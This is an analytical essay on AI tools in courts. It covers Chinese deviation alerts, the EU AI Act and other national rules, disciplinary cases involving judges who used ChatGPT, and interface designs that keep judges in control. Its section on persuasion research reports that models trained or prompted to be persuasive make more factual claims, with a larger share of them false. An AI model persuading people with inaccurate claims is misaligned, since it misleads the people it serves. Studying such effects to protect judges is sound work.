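According to a 2023 report on court technology cited in Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*, over 97 per cent of Chinese courts had automatic case recommendation, 98 per cent had generative AI and 91 per cent had smart sentencing tools. The figure for generative AI is surprisingly high for that year and may include programs that merely fill in templates. Like the survey of CEPEJ's member states, these figures cover which institutions have the tools and don't measure how often judges use them.

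On 9 March 2026, Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that work on AI trial systems must proceed steadily and prudently. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that he also said AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. His remarks reaffirmed the 2022 principle unchanged, and Caixin's report mentions no new limit on deviation alerts.

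Papagianneas cites research in which lifelong accountability made judges more willing to resist their leaders, because they would have to answer for a bad decision themselves. But a judge who is solely responsible may also fear blame and want the software's output to support her decision. Sprick worries that judges will find comfort in letting AI "share responsibility" for difficult decisions, even though the law gives AI no responsibility.

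### Consistency, corruption and control

Defenders of these systems point to real problems in Chinese courts. The high court of Jiangxi province, whose supervision platform Papagianneas studied, reported that similar cases were getting different outcomes and that this endangered its credibility. It also struggled to handle the number of incoming cases. When the 2022 Opinions appeared, the state broadcaster CGTN (2022) stressed that AI could relieve judges' heavy workload by processing documents and drafting judgments.

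Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* argues that requiring judges to check precedent unifies their standards and helps them with hard cases. It also lets citizens predict what a court will do and plan accordingly. In the repair claim, a garage that knows the usual award can settle without going to court. This is a good argument for making judges look at earlier cases, but a weaker one for making them explain themselves to a superior, since a judge can learn from a comparison nobody else sees.

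Deviation alerts can help control corruption only if someone other than the judge sees them, because a judge who has taken a bribe will not report her own lenient sentence. The old system of approval by leaders had also allowed widespread corruption and improper interference, and software that records what leaders do can protect judges from them. Yibin's rules prohibited oral instructions, and its platform made leaders choose from a fixed list of measures and recorded their choice. An honest judge may well prefer a recorded request to reconsider over a private oral one.

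Alerts are an imprecise way to find corrupt judges, however. Suppose that ten of 1,000 sentences result from bribes and all ten are low enough to trigger a warning. If unusual facts lead honest judges to impose another 50 sentences that also trigger one, five out of six warnings concern honest judges. A corrupt judge who knows the threshold can also avoid a warning by staying just inside it. The alerts in this example would still help an investigator by narrowing the search from 1,000 cases to 60, but the investigator could review those 60 after judgment, when the warning could no longer change the outcome.

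Courts can also automate checks that do not favour any outcome. Shanghai's "206 System", for example, checks that the file in a criminal case contains each required piece of evidence. A judge who receives a warning that a document is missing learns something she can verify, and she can still convict or acquit. (The same system also recommends sentences, to which this defence does not apply.)

Critics think control is part of the purpose. One provincial high court told Luo that it was moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". In Luo's account, judges increasingly start from a recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it. Luo also says the alerts create a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges at a court in Jiangsu said a platform that drafts whole judgments offered "multiple-choice justice" and left them little room to add their own views.

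Papagianneas writes that Chinese courts are supposed to apply the law in routine cases while letting the party-state intervene when it sees its interests at stake. Platforms that detect sensitive cases make both easier, because leaders can leave most judges alone and still find the cases they want to influence. In *Automating Fairness?*, Rachel Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn that the growing interest in governing by algorithm could become intertwined with attacks on judicial authority around the world.

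Recording can both protect judges, as defenders claim, and control them, as critics claim, since a platform can restrain a meddling division head and still serve the political leadership. Which effect is stronger depends on how people use the platforms, and there is little evidence about that. Luo drew on fieldwork and documents and did not measure how often an alert changes a judgment. Papagianneas relied largely on courts' reports on their own model projects and drew no conclusion about the projects' effect on judges.

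Even so, Jiangxi admitted in its report that some local courts hardly used the platform, which suggests that its control was less complete than its designers intended. Jiangxi also reported that first-instance judges, who were invited to object through the platform when a higher court reversed their rulings, were reluctant to do so, and that the higher judges disliked it when they did.

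## Where the principle is law, and what happens when it is broken

Under China's 2022 Opinions, AI output is only reference material, but a judge's superiors may still question her when she deviates from it. Other countries' rules leave similar gaps, because a rule can forbid several different things: replacing the judge with software, treating the output as binding, making her use the tool, or demanding reasons when she departs from the output. Almost every court system with written rules forbids replacing the judge. Only the CEPEJ guidelines appear to expressly forbid demanding reasons, and they are soft law.

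A judge in the repair claim who objects to the "Reason for deviation" box would therefore also want a binding rule. In the European Union, the obvious place to look is the AI Act.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) of that annex covers systems meant to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals only help courts interpret a regulation's articles, and no article of the Act bans AI from replacing judges' decision-making.

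The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the categories and give examples for courts. A tool that drafts decisions in small claims is high-risk, even if it relies on templates, because it works so close to the decision. The tool that proposes 2,500 euros in the repair claim is therefore high-risk. So is a program that picks precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply. A keyword search of a case-law database is not high-risk. Suppliers cannot avoid the label by splitting a tool into harmless modules. If one module extracts the facts, another finds similar cases and a third writes text for the judgment, the Commission considers what they do together.

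A program that puts the events in a case file in date order is not high-risk, as long as it draws no conclusions from them. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a chronology that leaves out the email in which the garage admits fault can change the result as much as a bad legal analysis would. The Commission accepts that a transcription tool might become high-risk if it also selects the key arguments from a hearing. Summarizing the customer's emails involves the same kind of selection, so it should also count as high-risk, though the examples leave this unclear.

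Another exempt tool would suit the repair claim. It compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions she has not addressed, without suggesting answers. It could have pointed her to the missing email, and because it runs only after she has written her draft, it would not have anchored her first view of the award.

For high-risk systems, the important provision is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text. The supplier must deliver the system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it in any particular situation, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. These requirements do much to make the output non-binding, and they also count against compulsory use.

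Article 14 does not mention reasons, however. A judge who has to type two sentences before she changes 2,500 to 4,000 can still override the system, so the box probably complies. She could reply that the box makes her oversight less effective and feeds the bias the article warns about. That argument is reasonable, but a court president could answer that the Act sets requirements for the system, not for what a judge's superiors may ask of her. The article also protects whoever the court has assigned to oversee the tool. That person should be the judge, but the text doesn't require it.

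Article 14 does not yet apply to court tools. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market or in service by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

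A court that installed its drafting tool in 2026 and never significantly changed the tool's design could thus use it until August 2030 without Article 14 applying. In practice the wait may be shorter, because suppliers often replace the language model inside such a tool, and a new model may well count as a significant change.

### Brazil's two resolutions

Brazil made the principle binding on its courts five years before CEPEJ adopted its guidelines. In *Resolução Nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020), the National Council of Justice (CNJ) required systems to let judges and staff review a proposed decision, and the data behind it, without being bound in any way by the AI's solution. Courts had to tell the parties that the proposal was non-binding. Anyone who developed or used a system in breach of the resolution faced an investigation and possibly punishment.

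For criminal cases, the 2020 resolution also prohibited tools that checked whether a defendant was a repeat offender from suggesting a conclusion worse for the defendant than the judge would have reached without them. The judge's unaided decision is the right comparison, but nobody could apply it to an individual case, because a judge who has seen the output can't know what she would have decided without it.

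CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) repealed the earlier text and was written with generative AI in mind. It keeps the ban on binding users in any way to the AI's solution, describes the output as "consultative and non-binding", and bars systems from restricting or replacing the user's final authority. It also prohibits tools whose results nobody can review or change. The resolution contains no express right to refuse a tool, but it provides only that judges and staff "may" use generative AI.

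The annex to the 2025 resolution separates drafting from judging better than most rules do. A system that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts, including the amount of damages, is high-risk. A system that writes supporting text is low-risk if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. In the repair claim, the use is low-risk if the judge decides on 4,000 euros and asks the tool to put her reasons into prose, but high-risk if she asks it what the customer should get. The same language model can do both, so the category depends on what she asks it to do.

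When a court offers no generative AI tool of its own, a Brazilian judge who has had the required training may subscribe privately to a commercial one. She may not use it for high-risk purposes, so she could have it polish her reasons but not propose the award, though it is hard to see how anyone would check whether she kept to that limit.

The annex also classifies software that detects deviations from patterns of decisions as low-risk, provided that it serves the court internally, helps to make case law uniform and does not replace human assessment. A Brazilian court could therefore build something like Jiangsu's warning system without the impact assessment that high-risk tools need. The resolution neither entitles a superior to make a judge explain a deviation nor expressly forbids it. The judge's best argument would be that a duty to explain is itself a "kind of tie" to the AI's solution.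 The wording is broad enough to support this argument, and a Brazilian court might accept it.

A Brazilian judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it in the text, which partly explains why so few disclose their use systematically. But the court's internal system must log the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The people who run the court may therefore know more about a judge's use of AI than the parties do. If the log also kept rejected drafts, which the resolution does not require, a superior could use them to ask a judge why he departed from them.

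Enforcement has become gentler since 2020. A national committee with members from the courts, the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society now monitors breaches "without disciplinary character". It can still refer its findings to a body with the power to act.

### Spain and Italy

Spain's rule that a draft is produced only when the judge wants one is the most concrete protection against compulsory use. The judge must also be free to change all of the draft. The Consejo General del Poder Judicial restricts judges to tools supplied by the council or by the authorities that run the courts. They may use a commercial chatbot for background study, but only with public information and never with case data. A judge who breaks these rules may face liability under the organic law on the judiciary.

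The council cites the CEPEJ guidelines in the preamble to the instruction, less than eight weeks after their adoption, but it did not include a ban on requiring judges to give reasons for departing from an AI result. It may have thought the ban unnecessary, since AI results may not condition a judge's freedom of judgment "directly or indirectly", and a form that makes a judge justify each departure arguably does so indirectly. But the instruction mostly covers what judges may do with AI, and barely addresses what a court president may ask them.

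Older law may fill part of the gap. Spain's organic law on the judiciary lets higher judges correct how a lower judge applies the law only when they hear an appeal. A court president who demanded that a judge explain a figure of 4,000 euros, and hinted that 2,500 would have been wiser, would risk breaking that law whether or not software had suggested the lower figure. A program that collected the same explanations "to improve the model" would be harder to challenge under that law, because collecting them doesn't correct a judge's decision.

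A Spanish bill would make a directorate of the judicial council, rather than a government agency, responsible for supervising high-risk court AI under the AI Act. The council asked for this role to protect judicial independence, which is a good reason. But a judge who felt pressed to follow a tool would then be complaining to a body that can also discipline her.

Italy chose a shorter rule. Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, the country's general law on AI, reserves to magistrates every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and which measures to adopt. This forbids replacing judges with AI and implies that AI output cannot bind them, but the article does not address whether judges can be required to use AI or must give reasons for departing from its suggestions. Until the AI Act is fully in place, the justice ministry decides which AI tools the ordinary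 courts may test and use. The Digital Omnibus has prolonged this interim arrangement.

### Keeping generative AI away from the decision

Some courts avoid most of these problems by keeping generative AI out of decisions. According to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*, that court's guidelines for judges state that generative AI must not be used for judicial decision-making. Court-approved tools may organise and find case materials, produce summaries and chronologies, help with research and proofread. Digital Watch does not list drafting judgments among the permitted tasks.

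The Kerala High Court in India issued a similar policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges and staff may not use AI tools to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for limited support, and the courts must keep a record of each use. A breach can lead to disciplinary action.

An advantage of the stricter rule, which bars tools from recommending outcomes, is that judges have no recommendations to depart from. There is then little need for a ban on demanding their reasons for departing. The rule also removes drafts that might anchor a judge's award. But courts lose the time that drafts save, which matters more in a district court with a long backlog than in a supreme court.

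Victoria's stricter rule still allows summaries, so it does not solve the problem of the missing email. The court says such uses are no substitute for reading or listening to the evidence and submissions. This is right, but it means that a judge who wanted a summary because she was short of time must still read or listen to all the material herself.

New York's court system allows more. Its interim policy of October 2025 lets judges and staff use approved tools to help with writing. A judge can therefore delegate the drafting of a decision, but not the decision itself.

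A judge who decides before the tool writes has clearly not delegated her judgment. It is much less clear whether she has when she starts from the tool's draft, agrees with it after some thought and signs. She may have judged the case, or only failed to find anything wrong with the draft. Brazil's annex handles this situation better than a general ban on delegating judgment, because its test is whether the instructions on the merits came from her.

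The stricter courts reply that a judge often discovers what she thinks by writing, and an award that seemed obvious may no longer seem right when she tries to justify it. If so, a judge who delegates the drafting also gives up part of the judging. This seems true of hard cases, but for an unpaid invoice with no defence, writing the draft herself is probably not worth an hour of her time.

### Which rules cover a demand for reasons

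The table compares the instruments that allow AI some role in preparing decisions. "Silent" means the text has no express rule, not that the practice is lawful.

| Instrument | Replacing the judge | Binding the judge | Compelling use | Demanding reasons for departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPEJ guidelines (soft law) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| EU AI Act | Rejected in a recital | Overseer must be able to override | Overseer must be able not to use the system | Silent |
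| Brazil, 2020 (repealed) | A competent authority must review every proposal | Forbidden | Silent | Silent |
| Brazil, 2025 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Judges "may" use tools | Silent |
| Spain, 2023 and 2026 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Drafts only at the judge's will | Silent |
| Italy, 2025 | Forbidden | Implied | Silent | Silent |
| China, 2022 | Forbidden | Reference only | Users may decline | Silent |

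UNESCO launched its guidelines on 4 December 2025, the day CEPEJ's plenary opened. They offer courts worldwide 15 principles and a benchmark for their own rules. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* says the guidelines emphasise human oversight, auditability and ethical use, but it mentions no rule about departures from the principles.

It is unclear why the last column is so empty. Some legislators may have assumed that a judge need not explain rejecting output that does not bind her. Others may never have considered the question, which arises only once a court has a tool that recommends outcomes and a manager who counts how often judges disagree with it. China's case is different because its courts have deviation alerts, and a general ban would interfere with them.

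The silence matters less where the general law already protects judges from their superiors, as in Spain. It matters more for pressure from the software itself, such as a pop-up window, because constitutional guarantees of independence were written with ministers and court presidents in mind, and a judge would struggle to use one against software.

### What reviewing bodies have done

The decided cases are about judges who relied on AI too much or carelessly. No known case concerns a judge who got into trouble for rejecting a tool's suggestion.

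The leading case comes from Colombia. In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena ruled on appeal that an autistic child's health insurer had to cover the child's care without charging the family fees. The judge asked ChatGPT several legal questions, including whether an autistic minor was exempt from such fees, and reproduced the questions and answers in his judgment. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court held that he had not delegated his function, because he had reached and reasoned his decision from the law and earlier cases before he used ChatGPT.

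The court let the judge's reasoning stand but criticised how he had used the tool, stressing that judges must be open about such use and verify the output. It ordered the body that governs Colombia's judiciary to issue guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

The weakness of the Colombian test is that it depends on the order of events, but an appeal court sees only the finished judgment. A judge who asked the chatbot first could still write his own reasons above its answers, and the text would look the same. The Cartagena judge at least disclosed the exchange by printing it.

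In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled the conviction of a man sentenced to two and a half years in prison for robbery, and ordered a new trial before another judge. The trial judge had accidentally left in his judgment a line from a chatbot offering him a re-edited section, without citations and ready to copy and paste. The appeal court considered that he had delegated part of the reasoning, and that nobody could now reconstruct how much of it was his. Delegating it was the fault, and his failure to disclose this made it worse, because disclosing what he had asked the chatbot might have shown that the decision was his own.

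A Spanish judge made almost the same mistake with a very different result. The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026) reports that a member of a provincial court gave case files to ChatGPT, presented the resulting draft to the other judges on the panel as his own analysis, and forgot to delete his prompts and the chatbot's replies before filing the ruling. According to *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia*, the official in charge of the disciplinary case objected to the use of AI as a partial substitute for judging, not to AI as such. He proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine.

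A majority of the judicial council's disciplinary commission refused to go that far. It found that the judge had used ChatGPT as an aid and not as a substitute, and fined him 1,000 euros for revealing case information outside official channels. The public prosecutor had wanted no sanction. Legally, the judge was at fault for the disclosure, not for delegating his work or for keeping his use of ChatGPT from his colleagues. He would not have committed that offence if he had done the same thing with a tool supplied by the council.

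The decisions of the Esquel court and the Spanish commission may be consistent. An appeal court can annul a judgment if it seriously doubts that a judge did the reasoning, but a disciplinary body needs proof that the judge committed an offence on a fixed list before it can punish him. The Spanish judge also sat with colleagues who could have challenged the draft, whereas the Argentine judge convicted a man while sitting alone. Still, passing off a chatbot's draft as one's own analysis seems more serious than a data breach, and 1,000 euros is a mild penalty for it.

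False citations are much easier to deal with. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals in the United States reviewed an order refusing to reopen a woman's divorce. The trial judge had apparently signed a text prepared by the husband's lawyer, which relied on two cases that do not exist. The appeal court suspected that generative AI had invented them, vacated the order and fined the lawyer 2,500 dollars. It did not have to work out who had really decided the case, because the order could not stand without the missing authorities.

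The Portugal Post reports similar problems elsewhere. Some US federal judges conceded that orders their staff had produced with AI contained many errors. In Portugal, the president of the Supreme Court confirmed disciplinary proceedings for gross negligence against judges whose rulings cited non-existent precedents and the wrong statutory provisions. The country's judicial council responded by recommending that judges declare any use of AI in the written judgment.

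In all these cases the judge, or whoever wrote the draft, left evidence. The Cartagena judge published his questions, two others forgot to delete theirs, and anyone with a case-law database could discover the invented precedents. Better models invent fewer cases, and a tool built into a court's own system may not leave any stray chatbot text in the judgment. A judge who spends three minutes on a clean draft judgment for 2,500 euros and signs it has broken CEPEJ's rule on thorough review and Spain's rule on critical validation, but neither the customer nor the appeal court could tell from the judgment.

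## How to design a tool that only suggests

Nobody can tell from a clean judgment how carefully the judge read the file, so a court has to protect her freedom to decide earlier, in the software. Suppose the draft order for 2,500 euros is already on the screen when she opens the repair claim, with "Award as proposed" ticked. She can sign it with one click, but to award anything else she has to open a menu, choose "Manual order" and start from a blank page. The draft deducts a refund of 1,500 euros without citing a document, and a chat window offers to explain why the deduction is correct. She can hide drafts in the settings, but they return the next morning.

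The judge does not have to follow this draft, but every feature of the screen makes her more likely to do so. A court could change each of these features, most of them cheaply, though the evidence that the changes work is uneven.

### Why persuasive models are a problem

In paragraph 59, CEPEJ asks developers not to prioritise persuasive power, and it cites a single experiment, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). In it, 820 people in the United States debated questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after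 the debate.

When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81.7 per cent higher than in debates between two people. For example, if a human opponent moved one person in three, GPT-4 would move almost one in two. Without the details, the odds were 21.3 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 participants and puts the first figure at 81.2 per cent.

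This only weakly supports paragraph 59, because the clear effect depended on data that there is no reason for a court tool to hold. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Later work supports the paragraph better, but for a different reason.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Giving a model personal data about the participant added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell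 from 78 to 62 per cent. A developer who trains a model to win a judge's agreement may therefore produce a tool whose drafts contain many factual claims, with a larger share of them false.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The models still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. After the same debaters were coached, the models' advantage disappeared once the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that offers little protection in court, where the judge may sign a decision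 the same day.

Judges may be much harder to persuade than these participants, who were members of the public discussing politics. Judges deal with advocacy every day and can check it against the case file. A draft order may also be less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking with a model shifted opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message.

Even so, a court can use these results without training a model. It can remove the chat window that generates arguments for the draft, limit the draft to the findings the award needs, and instruct the model to be accurate instead of convincing. It can also compare suppliers, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found Claude models the most persuasive of those it tested and Grok the least. But choosing a model only for being the least persuasive would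 be a mistake, because it might also be the worst at law.

### How a reasoned draft differs from a score

According to *Man and machine*, scores alone have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions overall. A draft order may influence judges more, because it already contains findings and a decision.

Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, calls this the "First Draft Trap", arguing that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft takes the theory of the case from the machine and then only edits it. Martin, who runs a legal technology company, relies on general research about anchoring and not on a test of drafts, but the argument fits the repair claim well, because a judge can correct every sentence of a draft about how much to deduct from 4,000 euros without asking whether to deduct anything.

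However, a draft with reasons also gives the judge something to check, unlike a score. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. "The garage refunded 1,500 euros" is therefore a useful reason if one click opens the bank statement, while "the customer was partly to blame" is less useful because she would have to reread the emails to check it. A draft may be safer than a score on simple facts but more dangerous on matters of judgment.

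### Making the draft wait

The simplest protection against anchoring is to produce a draft only when the judge asks, as Spain requires. This costs almost nothing to build, but a judge with a full caseload may ask for the draft at once and lose the protection.

A court can go further and have the judge record a provisional view first. In *The Order of Work*, a plan for court software, the American judge Schlegel sets out such a sequence. The software starts by checking deadlines and citations. A clerk or other reviewer must then certify a first analysis of the case before the software will produce timelines, summaries and a memo without conclusions. It can draft only after the judge has reviewed the record and settled the direction. Schlegel recommends starting with limited matters because he considers current tools unready for complex appeals.

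Some judges already work this way without special software. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has decided how to rule.

No known trial has tested "decide first" software with judges or lawyers. In other fields, committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, according to *AI Watchdog*. But it does not remove anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own estimates still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. If a judge did the same after provisionally deciding on 4,000 euros and then seeing 2,500 in the AI's draft, the award would be about 3,250. Meeting halfway can be sensible when both figures are honest estimates of the same quantity,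 but not when the question is whether the garage paid a refund.

Recording a view can also make a judge stubborn. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. If the judge had overlooked that the garage had paid the refund, her note might lead her to dismiss a correct draft.

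The tool can avoid anchoring the judge by drafting only the outcome she has chosen, but then the draft will not test her decision. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warns that generative AI tends to argue for whatever conclusion the question implies. That suits an advocate but can worsen a judge's confirmation bias. Before writing the order, the tool should therefore list any documents that count against her figure.

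*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the extra steps that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. A frustrated judge on her fortieth file may type a single letter into the box just to make the draft appear.

The note should be private to the judge, because a court president who could compare each provisional figure with the final award could ask judges why they had or had not followed the draft. The software should delete the note when the judge signs the decision, unless she agrees to its use in research on the tool's influence.

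### The outcome field, the work of disagreeing and a second draft

The software should leave the outcome blank until the judge fills it in. This takes one click and prevents a preset answer from deciding the case when she runs out of time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with an AI tool for court staff, shows how that could happen. Law students had ten minutes per case to check whether creditors had met the legal requirements for judgments against people who never responded. When time ran out, the website counted every unanswered requirement as satisfied. This was only a rule of the experiment, but in a real court it would let a creditor win because the reviewer ran out of time.

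Accepting, editing and rejecting a draft should also take about the same effort. A judge who changes a figure from 2,500 to 4,000 should not lose the whole text. The tool could mark the sentences that no longer fit and rewrite them as quickly as it wrote the first version. She could then compare the two drafts without spending an hour writing the second one herself.

The danger is that the tool could produce equally smooth reasons for 1,000 euros. Writing the reasons can show a judge that her figure is wrong, and she loses that check if the software will justify any number she types. As a fair compromise, she could write the decisive finding herself, such as which mechanic she believes and why, and leave the rest to the tool.

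Another option is to show her two drafts, one for each side. Only the garage's draft would deduct the refund, and that difference would prompt her to check the invoices. Martin similarly proposes that lawyers ask for three different framings of a problem, each with its strongest argument and most serious weakness, before they ask for any draft.

Some evidence from outside the courts supports this approach. Salvi and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and others in which reading debates between expert models helped people answer questions, and helped more when the models were more persuasive. Persuasiveness may do less harm, or even some good, when both sides have it. But no known study has tested opposed drafts with judges. The earlier finding that stronger AI advocates win more often suggests that one model should write both drafts, at the same length.

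Two drafts also take twice as long to read, and a judge who sees figures of 2,500 and 4,000 may be inclined to choose a figure in between. If the model missed the email in which the garage admits fault, both drafts will probably omit it.

### Links to the file, and no answer without a source

CEPEJ wants systems to be able to give the specific source of each generated statement. The Default Assistant, a tool built by Worledge and colleagues, unusually checks the passages it will rely on before it writes a recommendation. It retrieves the relevant pages of the file, and a language model picks out the quotations and tables that bear on a requirement. The software looks for each one in the original document and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation based on the remaining passages. The user can open the page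 and see the quotation highlighted.

Worledge and colleagues designed their tool with judges and staff attorneys of the Los Angeles Superior Court, where the attorneys have about four minutes per case. In an audit of 188 default judgments that the court had granted, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10 per cent should have been for a smaller sum. Even before AI was involved, the creditor's request had worked much like a draft order.

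In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the tool. Students with the tool were 6 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 26 per cent faster. The gains were largest where they had to search many pages for the answer. For example, they made 62 per cent fewer errors about the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

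An experiment by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, also suggests that pointing to the text works better than paraphrasing it. They gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while the summary changed nothing. (Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI.)

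Links can show that a quotation is real, but not that the tool has found everything relevant. They might even reassure the judge enough that she doesn't look for more.

The tool should not make a statement if it finds no source for it. CEPEJ asks only for an alert when the software cannot verify generated content against official legal databases. In the repair claim, the tool would replace the deduction of 1,500 euros with a notice that it had found no proof of a refund. The notice should not say "no refund was paid", because that would be a finding of fact, and the receipt might be in a badly scanned attachment.

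### An explanation that eight judges set aside

A safeguard that seems sensible to its designers can still fail with judges. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactual explanations, a safeguard that many researchers had recommended. Such an explanation tells the user what small change to the facts would have changed the tool's output. It might show that the tool would have recommended a milder option if the defendant had missed one hearing instead of two. A judge who learns that the recommendation depends on one minor fact could decide to trust it less.

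Eight sitting judges from two American states thought aloud as they decided the cases of invented defendants. All of them already used the risk tool at work. They saw the recommendation and made a decision, then saw the explanation and could change their minds.

At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed hearing, and several wanted to know more about a pending charge that did not exist. Once they understood, they generally ignored the explanations, because they had to decide about the actual person in front of them. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on how to use the explanations. Nearly all of the next four judges could explain the idea well, but they too generally ignored the explanations.

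Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause. Judges often ask what would have happened if a party had acted differently, but here they had to ask how software would have behaved. Eight judges are a small sample, though their reactions were strikingly consistent. The misreading is dangerous because a judge could detain someone over a conviction that appears only in the explanation. In the repair claim, a note that the award would be 3,500 euros "without the second mechanic's letter" might lead the judge to think the garage had withdrawn the letter.

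In the interviews, one judge said that the people introducing the tool had asked judges to follow its recommendations so that researchers could assess how well it worked. Its developer and policymakers had said that judges were not required or expected to do so. Changing the interface cannot fix this problem, because a single such request in a training session can undo careful design.

### What existing tools do

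CourtNav, an Indian system, comes closest to a tool that makes no suggestion about the outcome. A judge says "go to paragraph 23" or describes a passage, and the software scrolls to it and highlights it. If the evidence is insufficient, it lists a few possible passages or gives no answer. *CourtNav* (Khadloya, Juvekar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the system's developers, reports a test in which lawyers used it on 15 documents of 50 to 350 pages. Finding a passage from a description took about six seconds instead of 200, not counting the time needed to read and verify it.

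Even finding passages involves some judgment. One of CourtNav's sample commands is to highlight "the contradiction in the cross-examination", which assumes there is one. CourtNav also produces summaries on request. These link to their sources, but they can still leave out an important email, as any other tool's summaries can.

| Feature | CourtNav | Default Assistant | Schlegel's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
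| Recommends an answer | No | Yes, on each requirement | No |
| When help appears | When the user asks | Beside each question | After a person certifies a first analysis |
| Drafts decisions | No | No | Yes, after the judge sets the direction |
| Links to sources | Highlights passages | Shows quotations found in the file | Links citations to cases and exhibits |
| If evidence is missing | Offers options or no answer | Flags the requirement | Not specified |
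| Tested with | Lawyers | Law students | Nobody |

CourtNav has had only a pilot and the Default Assistant only a proof of concept, so neither shows how well these features work in daily use. Courts elsewhere use generative AI on a large scale, including Shenzhen's drafting system and JudgeGPT, which *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested in a trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges. But the known figures for Shenzhen do not show how well the features work either.

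### An off switch that works

The right to opt out of suggestions is meaningful only if the tool stays off until the judge turns it on again, and her superiors should not receive a list of judges who have opted out. She should also be able to switch off drafts but keep the citation checks and the search function. The court has to keep its old templates and enough trained staff for her to work without the tool, which costs money every year even if few judges opt out.

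A judge may also need to switch off a single legal rule. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay requirements. A tool built on the old reading would keep marking evidence as sufficient until someone rewrote its instructions. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of lock-in is an open problem.

### The repair claim on a different screen

With these changes, the judge opens the repair claim and finds the contract, invoices, emails and letters, along with a search box and a chronology with links. The screen shows no figure. She reads both mechanics' letters and types a private note: "4,000, unless driving on made it worse."

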